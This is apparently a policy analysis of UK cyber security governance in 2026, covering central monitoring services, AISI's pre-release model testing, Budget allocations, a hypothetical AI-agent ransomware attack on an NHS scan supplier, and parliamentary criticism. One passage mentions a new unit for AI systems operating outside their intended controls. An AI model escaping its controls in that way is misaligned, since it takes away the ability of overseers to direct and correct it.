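The Government Cyber Unit has already learned that a central body can achieve little by issuing instructions. The British state consists of about 465 ministries, agencies and other public bodies, each with its own leaders, budget and systems. Under the 2022 strategy, the centre set standards and each body managed its own risks. In 2025 the National Audit Office, which checks public spending for Parliament, found that the strategy had no proper implementation plan and that there was no way to tell whether it was working.

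Breandán Knowlton-Hung, the civil service's deputy chief information security officer, told a conference in September that departments lacked the money, the systems or the people to act, and had not refused to do so (Poireault, 2026, *UK Government Shifts to Service-Led Cyber Governance After Audit*). The audit found that one in three cyber security posts was vacant or filled by a temporary contractor.

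His office now reserves its authority for a few risks where one failure could harm everyone. Elsewhere it offers services that departments want to use. The best example is the vulnerability-monitoring service that Narayan praised in October. It scans thousands of public bodies for about a thousand kinds of weakness visible from the internet, and tells the right person about each one. The median time to repair weaknesses in organisations' internet domains has fallen from 50 days to eight, though about half of those repairs still take longer than eight days. Knowlton-Hung stressed that the centre ordered none of the repairs.

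This is somewhat encouraging for the parts of the national plan that rely on persuasion. But fixing a domain setting is usually cheap, and most of the work is done once a service has pointed out the mistake. A hospital that is told to replace its oldest computers still has nearly all of the work to do. Jarvis also has less authority over private companies than the unit has over departments.

### How AISI gets to see new models

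AISI has more than 100 technical specialists, and what they can learn depends on which models they can test. In October Narayan said that officials had spent several weeks working with developers and the US government to "retain" pre-release access to the most powerful models. The talks ran from the King's gathering of AI developers at Dumfries House in Scotland to the United Nations General Assembly in New York, and preceded AISI's tests of Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

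The word "retain" suggests that Britain had been at risk of losing access. The American ban in June on foreigners using Anthropic's strongest models had shown how that could happen. Without early access, the NCSC would have to rely on developers' own tests to learn what a new model can do, or wait to find out from attacks.

AISI cannot stop a release either. In the Cabinet Office announcement, Narayan asked developers "do not release the system" if they could not control the risks, which suggests that ministers have no power to block a model. The AI amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill might give the government a right to test models, if its critics have read it correctly, but enforcing that right against an American company would be difficult, especially if the US government objected.

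### What moved in 2026

At the start of 2026, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) handled most of this work. It was responsible for AI and for cyber security policy, and it housed the new Government Cyber Unit. In January, City AM's *Labour pencils £210m cyber plan to curb escalating attacks* described the unit's job as coordinating risk management and incident response.

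After Burnham replaced Starmer in July, those duties went to different departments. Martin reports that national cyber security policy now lies with DCMS, which also covers museums and sport. Science went to the enlarged Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. Narayan made his October statement on AI from the Cabinet Office.

Jarvis's position changed less, as Burnham kept him as Security Minister. Starmer had already given him a post in the Cabinet Office alongside his Home Office one in September 2025. Jarvis and Narayan both work through the Cabinet Office, which should make it easier to plan for attacks that use AI.

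Responsibility for insecure software is split more awkwardly. The business department sponsors the Law Commission's review of product liability, while DCMS is responsible for cyber security. The Budget's consultation on liability for breaches has no lead department yet. Lloyd holds posts in both departments, so she is the obvious person to connect them, but an arrangement that depends on one minister could end at the next reshuffle.

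### An attack on a hospital supplier

Suppose a private company with 300 staff and a turnover of £40 million reads X-rays and other scans for six NHS hospitals in England. On a Friday night, criminals use an AI agent to attack an unpatched server. By Saturday morning, the agent has copied the scans and locked the originals, and the criminals demand £500,000.

#### Who is told

The company has to tell the hospitals that somebody has stolen their patients' data, and the hospitals have 72 hours to tell the data protection regulator. Most of the company's other duties depend on laws that Parliament has not yet passed.

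| | In December 2026 | If both bills pass as described |
|---|---|---|
| Does the company report to the health regulator? | No; the hospitals do, if their own services suffer badly enough | Yes, within 24 and 72 hours, but only if the regulator has named it a critical supplier |
| Does it have to report the ransomware? | No | Yes, within 72 hours and again after 28 days |
| Does the NCSC have to hear about it? | No | It gets copies of a critical supplier's reports |
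| May the company pay? | Yes, unless sanctions or terrorism law forbids it | Only if the ban leaves out suppliers |

If the regulator had named the company a critical supplier, the rules in the right-hand column would apply, and its staff would have to send four reports in 28 days, two under each bill, while also trying to recover the scans. The hospitals would send their own reports. A single form that went to everyone entitled to see it would avoid most of the repetition.

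#### Who helps

A private incident-response firm, paid by the company or its insurer, would probably do most of the rebuilding. The NCSC takes on only a minority of reported incidents, but it would very likely advise on an attack that disrupted six hospitals. Specialist police officers can support the company and collect evidence. The NHS would send urgent patients elsewhere for their scans.

The National Agentic Security Unit might have no part in this. *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026) describes its task as detecting and responding to AI systems that operate outside their intended controls, but the criminals' agent did what they told it to do. That description suggests that the unit will deal with runaway agents and leave criminals to the NCSC and the police.

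#### Who can compel

In England the health department regulates hospitals under the 2018 rules. It can order a hospital to improve its security or fine it up to £17 million, although a fine would take money from the service the department is trying to protect. It has no such power over the scan company unless the new Bill passes and officials name the company a critical supplier.

The data protection regulator can already punish suppliers. In March 2025 it fined Advanced, a software company that serves the NHS, £3.07 million over a ransomware attack in August 2022. The fine may persuade other suppliers to take more care, but it came two and a half years after the attack, too late to help patients waiting for care. None of these bodies can make a supplier restore its service faster than its engineers can.

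#### Who answers to Parliament

MPs could question the Health Secretary about the hospitals, the Home Secretary about the police and the Foreign Secretary about GCHQ, which includes the NCSC. They could ask Jarvis about the plan and Narayan about the AI agent. They could not question Lloyd or Vallance in the Commons, because both sit in the House of Lords. DCMS would have to send another minister to answer MPs on cyber security policy.

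In an emergency the government normally puts one department in charge, which here would be the health department. That should work for the first week, but less well six months later, when an MP asks why nobody had noticed that six hospitals relied on one company with an unpatched server. Each hospital knew about its own contract but had no reason to know about the other five. The Bill would let the regulator name the company a critical supplier, but first somebody has to compare the six contracts. Nobody is clearly responsible for doing that, and the published plan could usefully assign the job.

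#### Several scanners, one server

Warnings about weak systems overlap too. A hospital can receive them from the government's monitoring service and from two NCSC services, Early Warning and Proactive Notifications. NERV may become a fourth source. Martin found no explanation in the Budget of how NERV would differ from the NCSC's existing scanning, and the agency declined to comment.

Duplicate warnings are a nuisance, but the greater risk is that the people running each service assume another service has covered a machine. The scan company is private, so the government's service does not cover it. An NCSC scan might have spotted the server if the weakness was visible from outside.

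### The Budget figures

John Healey, the Chancellor, presented his first Budget on 28 October 2026. The Treasury had announced much of the AI money four days earlier. These are the sums that bear on cyber security and the control of AI systems:

| | Amount | Period | Part of the £154 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NERV, the NCSC's vulnerability centre | £70 million | Not announced | Yes |
| Cyber Shield, first phase | £60 million | Not announced | Yes |
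| Cyber security of public services | £24 million | Not announced | Yes |
| AISI | £120 million | Four years | No |
| National Agentic Security Unit | £40 million | Not announced | No |
| **Total** | **£314 million** | | **£154 million** |

All five accompany the plan. The table leaves out the £210 million for the Government Cyber Action Plan and the £90 million for cyber resilience, which is the only money ministers have confirmed for the National Cyber Action Plan itself.

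#### Why the totals differ

Press reports and official releases give at least four totals for the same Budget. The smallest, £130 million, covers Cyber Shield and NERV, the two cyber defence projects in HM Treasury's announcement of 24 October. Adding the £24 million for public services gives the £154 million that the Cabinet Office quotes. That total excludes AISI and the National Agentic Security Unit, presumably because the Treasury counts them as AI security.

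The other two totals, "more than £600 million" before the Budget and "more than £700 million" on Budget day, cover AI as a whole. They include £165 million for protection against biological threats, which is larger than any line in the table, and money for British AI companies and chip design. Stan's account of the earlier package omits the £24 million and the £40 million, so they probably account for part of the increase. The larger total is more than four times Britain's cyber defence budget.

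Koopman reports that the £24 million will improve cyber security in hospitals, schools and local authorities. The trade press described a sum of the same size as money for extending the frontier AI hardening programme to the government's riskiest systems. These are very probably the same £24 million. England's roughly 22,000 state schools alone would get only about £1,100 each if it were shared equally among them, so it makes more sense as money for a central team than as grants.

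#### How much of it is new

Martin calls the £154 million new funding, and the Treasury describes AISI's £120 million as "additional". It is less clear whether the National Agentic Security Unit's £40 million is new. If the unit is the capability that the Defence Investment Plan was already due to fund, the government may have promised that money before the Budget.

The government has not published the periods over which Cyber Shield and NERV will spend their money, so nobody outside it can tell how large either project will be. AISI will get an average of £30 million a year in new money. Cyber Shield's £60 million would give it twice that if it had to spend the money in one year, but half as much per year if the money were spread over four. NERV's £70 million would pay for 350 people at £100,000 a year each over two years, or 140 people over five, with nothing left for computing in either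 case.

#### Where the money comes from

The money comes from general taxation and borrowing. HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026) describes all its policies as "fully funded over the forecast", which means the government's plans as a whole fit its borrowing rules. It does not mean that a particular tax pays for Cyber Shield.

The next spending review, in which the Treasury sets departments' budgets for several years, is due in 2027 and will probably determine whether Cyber Shield gets a second phase. Because the first phase is largely preparation, officials may have to argue for more money before they have many results to show.

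Several accompanying measures have no published budget:

- The AI Cyber Security Centre of Excellence in Manchester.
- AI verification. In October the Cabinet Office promised details of its support "in the coming months".
- The consultation on liability for cyber breaches, which should be cheap, since it commits the government only to asking questions.

Companies will pay for much of the rest. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill lets regulators recover their costs by charging the organisations they regulate. Those organisations also have to pay for any security improvements the regulators demand.

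Organisations like the scan company could miss out on financial help. The company is private, so the £24 million for public services would not reach it directly. With 300 staff, it is too large for the Cyber Essentials discount, which stops at 250. It could still use the NCSC's free warnings and advice, but it would have to pay for a new server, working backups and somebody to install patches, even though six hospitals depend on it.

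## How Parliament, industry and researchers received the plan

Nobody outside government could review the full text of the National Cyber Action Plan before publication, so by 6 December there was no informed judgement of the plan as a whole. People had reacted to Narayan's speech of 12 October, the long wait, and the ransomware measures that ministers released on 3 December. Praise or criticism of one of these is weak evidence about the others. A company that welcomed the speech was mostly welcoming accompanying measures, and a peer who complained about the wait could not know whether the text would be good.

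Of the three, the government has confirmed only the December measures for the plan, but they had been public for just three days. The Record reported in its headline that ministers were moving ahead with the ban while watering down the reporting rules. Many of the arguments about ransom payments date from the 2025 consultation, so they concern an earlier version of the proposals.

### The October speech

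Security vendors responded quickly. Richard Wainwright of Okta and Carla Baker of Palo Alto Networks welcomed the speech, Muncaster reported. Baker liked its emphasis on detecting threats early and said attackers were already using AI "at scale" to speed up intrusions and steal data.

Ingham quoted two more suppliers. Andy Ward of Absolute Security wanted ministers to make sure that the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill prepares the country for AI threats. His company had surveyed 250 chief information security officers in Britain and found that 42% of organisations had no formal cyber resilience strategy. The figure measures only whether a formal strategy exists, and an organisation can have one without having working backups. John Lucey of Cellebrite, which sells tools for digital investigations, said that "autonomy is moving faster than oversight".

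Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, who has no product to sell, also called for more rigorous testing of advanced models. Ingham reported that he was concerned about banks, markets and payment systems. His call supports the case for AISI's work, though he was not replying to Narayan.

The press was cautious. Woollacott asked whether the new pledges went far enough. Muncaster noted that officials were still working out many of the details, and said the one confirmed piece of good news was AISI's return to testing frontier models.

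Felix, Imperial's student newspaper, compared the speech with concerns raised by the AI companies themselves. A month earlier, Dario Amodei of Anthropic had urged the industry to "slow the pace" of capability gains, according to Carrillo (2026), in *Minister sets out AI defence plans at Imperial event*. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed, and Demis Hassabis of Alphabet, Google's parent company, said Amodei's essay pointed in the right direction. Narayan's appeal to developers to hold back systems they could not control was therefore less confrontational than it sounded, although agreeing with the principle is much easier than delaying a product.

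### The House of Lords report

The most substantial criticism came on 16 November from the House of Lords National Resilience Committee, in *Are we ready?* (2026). The cross-party committee had studied how well Britain could withstand emergencies of every kind, including war, pandemics and food shortages. It concluded that "the Government appears complacent and the UK is underprepared".

News coverage narrowed this finding. Headlines such as *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* (Martin, 2026) and *Government slammed for ‘complacent’ cyber resilience stance* (Kelly, 2026) applied the word "complacent" to cyber security, but the committee had used it about "potentially catastrophic risks" in general. The committee used some of its strongest language about medicines, saying it was "shocked" to learn that Britain gets 80% of the active ingredient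 for penicillin antibiotics from China.

The committee criticised cyber policy separately. It thought the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would set useful minimum standards but that "its scope is limited", and that the government's legislative programme was not keeping pace with the problems peers had heard about.

The committee sent its report to be printed on 29 October, the day after the Budget, so it is very unlikely to have considered the new money for Cyber Shield and NERV. It also could not have known what ministers would announce about ransomware in December.

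#### What the committee heard

Some of the most damaging evidence came from inside government, where officials have less reason than suppliers to exaggerate the problems. Michael Brunton-Spall, a deputy director at the Government Cyber Unit, told the National Resilience Committee (2026) on 16 April that the public sector had "extremely low levels of resilience". The first two years of the government's security checks had exposed widespread weakness in basic tasks: knowing which systems a department owns, watching them for intruders, and planning what to do after an attack. Ransomware had already left council workers unable to see the information they needed to protect vulnerable people.

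Brunton-Spall's evidence on AI is now out of date. He said that Anthropic's Mythos model had taken over a deliberately vulnerable test network, but that models did not seem to find new ways into well-secured ones. He described a change in the pace of attacks, not "a sudden change in that capability". That was a fair reading in April, but by December OpenAI's newest models had solved AISI's hardened Zero Energy network. The peers heard a milder account of the threat than officials would give now. This strengthens the peers' case for urgency but weakens Brunton-Spall's advice to concentrate on the basics.

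Peers also worried about failures spreading from one sector to another. If a cyber attack cut the power to a city, phone masts would drain their backup batteries, card payments would stop, and engineers would struggle to coordinate the repair. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, warned the committee that disruption in energy, transport, communications or finance can quickly affect the others, according to DIGIT's *Are We Unprepared For Major Cyber Disruption?* (2026). Oliver Neuberger of Accenture, a consultancy that sells cyber security services, similarly said that cloud computing removes some risks but leaves many organisations dependent on the same supplier.

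BT also raised a physical risk with the inquiry. Undersea cables carry about 95% of the world's data traffic, and BT said it had access to two ships for repairing them. One is French-owned and generally unavailable, and the other is 35 years old.

The committee's headline figures are weaker evidence than its witnesses' testimony. It said that Britain's defence systems face more than 90,000 attempted cyber attacks a year, but that total depends on what the defenders count as an attempt and doesn't show how many succeeded. The committee also put the cost of recovery from cyber attacks at £14.7 billion a year, but the NCSC uses the same figure for the total cost of malicious cyber activity, which presumably includes lost business as well as repairs.

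#### What it recommended

Most of the committee's recommendations concern emergencies in general. These bear most directly on cyber security:

- Extend cyber regulation beyond the organisations the Bill covers, and give regulators the staff and money to enforce it.
- Share intelligence about threats more effectively with the operators of critical national infrastructure.
- Set up a national programme to train specialists in AI, cyber security and cloud computing, partly to reduce dependence on other countries.
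- Examine the role of cyber insurance, including whether small and medium-sized firms can afford it.
- Require organisations to run regular stress tests, in which they rehearse a serious failure to find out what breaks.
- Prepare backup communications for long power cuts or damaged cables, and test them.

The recommendation on intelligence responds to energy companies, which had told the committee that they could not see enough classified information about threats to make long-term investment decisions. An electricity company may keep a control system for decades, so before choosing one it needs to know what hostile states are preparing to attack. Baroness Neville-Jones, a former security minister, told the National Resilience Committee (2026) in July that government "hugs" information to itself, which she called a serious failing.

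The House of Lords National Resilience Committee was less clear about how far to regulate business. Its summary proposed a legal duty for private and public organisations to run stress tests. Its announcement, UK Parliament's *Government must act urgently to prepare UK for growing risks* (2026), refers to "proportionate" requirements, with statutory duties for businesses essential to national resilience. The second version would spare most small firms and seems much more likely to become law.

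A House of Lords committee found that central government was holding back councils' efforts to prepare for large emergencies, as Ford (2026) reported for the local government press in *Lords inquiry finds councils left out of emergency planning*. The committee wants legal status and stable funding for Local Resilience Forums, in which councils, the emergency services and other local bodies plan together. The ransom payment ban makes these changes more urgent, because a council barred from paying has to keep social care running while it rebuilds its systems.

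### The missing plan and the government's reply

Baroness Northover, a Liberal Democrat member of the committee, applied its general criticism to the plan. In late November she told Martin that the situation was "unacceptable at a time of significant and escalating risk" and that the continued absence of a plan was "not just frustrating, it is serious". She spoke after the October speech and the Budget, neither of which had satisfied her, and a week before the ransomware announcement.

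Conservatives had attacked the government's record much earlier. In a debate on 11 March about Iranian cyber attacks, the Conservative peer Baroness Finn cited the National Audit Office's findings that 58 critical government IT systems had significant gaps in their resilience, and that the government did not know how vulnerable at least 228 old systems were (Parallel Parliament, *Iranian State-sponsored Cyber Attacks*, 2026). These findings are serious, but Labour had been in office for less than two years, which is too short a time for systems to become obsolete.

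Baroness Anderson, answering for the government in the same debate, pointed to the Bill and to a cyber action plan that "will be published this spring", as Parallel Parliament records. Ministers were using the unpublished plan to answer their critics, which helps to explain the irritation over the delays.

In a short reply to the Lords report, a Cabinet Office spokesperson thanked the committee, promised to review its work carefully, and agreed that national, regional and local bodies all had to act. "That is exactly what this government is doing," the spokesperson told Martin. The reply did not address the complaint that the Bill covers too little.

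Officials made a better case in November, when they argued that the delays gave a false impression of how much work was under way. While the plan was late, ministers launched the Cyber Resilience Pledge, the Government Cyber Unit ran its AI pilots, the NCSC published its blueprint for Cyber Shield, and the Chancellor funded the first phase.

But if so much could happen without the plan, the delays did less harm than Northover suggests, and the plan may also matter less than ministers suggest. Any harm most likely fell on organisations outside government. A hospital supplier setting its 2027 budget in autumn 2026 did not know which duties the plan would give it, or when. It would have learned more from the implementation schedule than from another pilot.

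### Is cyber security a low political priority?

Martin wrote on 26 November that successive delays had contributed to a perception that cyber security is a low political priority. The history gives this some support:

| Policy | What interrupted it |
|---|---|
| Consultation on ransomware, due in mid-2024 | Sunak called a general election |
| Introduction of the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, September 2025 | Cabinet reshuffle |
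| Publication of the National Cyber Action Plan, July 2026 | Starmer's resignation |

None of the interruptions had anything to do with cyber security, so ministers can fairly say they did not choose to neglect it. But every government faces interruptions, and the longest delays usually fall on policies that ministers consider less urgent.

The Budget, however, included £154 million for cyber defences, which is evidence that the chancellor considers the subject important. The sum is modest, at about 1% of what the government thinks cyber attacks cost the country in a year.

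The ransomware decision is stronger evidence that the government takes the problem seriously, because a ban takes up time in Parliament and will anger some of the organisations that have to obey it. But ministers also weakened the rest of the package, and all of it depends on a National Security Bill that has not yet reached Parliament. If that bill is also delayed, the sceptics will have a much stronger case.

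A more precise complaint would be that ministers treat AI as urgent but let ordinary cyber security wait. In October they tabled AI changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill a week after saying they were "considering" them, though the Bill itself had taken years to reach Parliament. Most of the new Budget money is for projects that use AI or guard against it, while the help for small firms with passwords, updates and backups dates from April.

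NCC Group, which sells security services, found that 51% of MPs thought the country was failing to keep pace with cyber risks and 47% thought it was unprepared for a major attack on critical infrastructure, Kelly reported. MPs' opinions are poor evidence of how secure that infrastructure is, but they suggest that a minister who wanted to do more would find support in the Commons.

Jamie MacColl of RUSI questioned the value of the Cyber Resilience Pledge in July, before the October speech, the Budget and the ransomware decision, so his remarks were not a judgement on any of those.

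### Where the critics contradict one another

The clearest disagreement is over regulation:

| Who | What they want or expect | Do they sell security products or services? |
|---|---|---|
| Lords committee | Wider cyber regulation and compulsory stress tests | No |
| Ward, Absolute Security | A Bill that prepares the country for AI threats | Yes |
| Wainwright, Okta | Kill switches considered as part of the Bill | Yes |
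| Baker, Palo Alto Networks | Incident reporting backed by live monitoring, but no "heavy-handed" rules | Yes |
| Witnesses to the Bill committee, including techUK | Clearer definitions, simpler reporting, support for voluntary frameworks | techUK represents companies that do |
| MacColl, RUSI | Expects regulation after the voluntary pledge | No |

The suppliers Okta and Palo Alto Networks both favour rules that would help them sell their own products. The rules may be good ideas, but ministers should ask for evidence from somebody who will not profit from them.

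The industry witnesses spoke about the Bill early in 2026, before the speech. According to techUK, they also wanted government to set an example by replacing its outdated systems. The Lords committee would surely agree with that, and the two sides could probably agree on simpler reporting forms as well, because a regulator with limited staff gains nothing from receiving the same facts three times. They mainly disagree about how many organisations should have legal duties.

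Neuberger's evidence helps only a little in settling that dispute. He told peers that heavily regulated industries such as finance were more mature in dealing with new rules, and that the law on telecoms security had required operators to make their networks more resilient. This shows that companies can learn to comply, but testing whether regulation makes them safer would require comparing how often regulated and unregulated companies suffer serious breaches and how fast they recover.

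Critics also disagree about who should be in charge. The committee wants a Cabinet minister responsible only for resilience, supported by a senior official. Paddy McGuinness, a former deputy national security adviser, is just as critical of the government's cyber plans. McGuinness answered "no" when asked whether they were adequate to the threat, Martin reported. But he told the committee in July that a senior minister already had the resilience job, and that such posts work only when the Prime Minister backs them. He said he had held just three powers himself: calling a meeting that people had to attend, interfering with departments' money through the Treasury, and getting the Prime Minister to reprimand a minister.

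McGuinness added that the Security Minister's role is "sometimes extremely strong and sometimes not". That is probably the best guide to Jarvis's prospects, since he too depends on powers that other people hold. A new resilience minister would also depend on them, and might compete with Jarvis for the Prime Minister's attention.

Northover wants ministers to act urgently, while the UnHerd article on the AI amendment criticised them for leaving Parliament almost no time to examine it. In October, peers defeated the government in a vote for regular reviews of whether the Bill was working. Such reviews partly resolve the conflict over speed because they let Parliament pass a law quickly and correct it later, although companies will not get back money they have already spent complying. Peers defeated the government a second time in a vote for a register of foreign powers that threaten Britain's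 cyber security.

The last contradiction is over how Britain should respond to its dependence on foreign technology. The Turing Institute warned the Lords committee that overseas cloud services and AI might become unavailable in a crisis, and the committee wants Britain to build its own expertise. The UnHerd article warned that regulating foreign AI developers would make them withhold their models. Training enough specialists will take years, and in the meantime British defenders will need foreign models, which tougher rules might delay.
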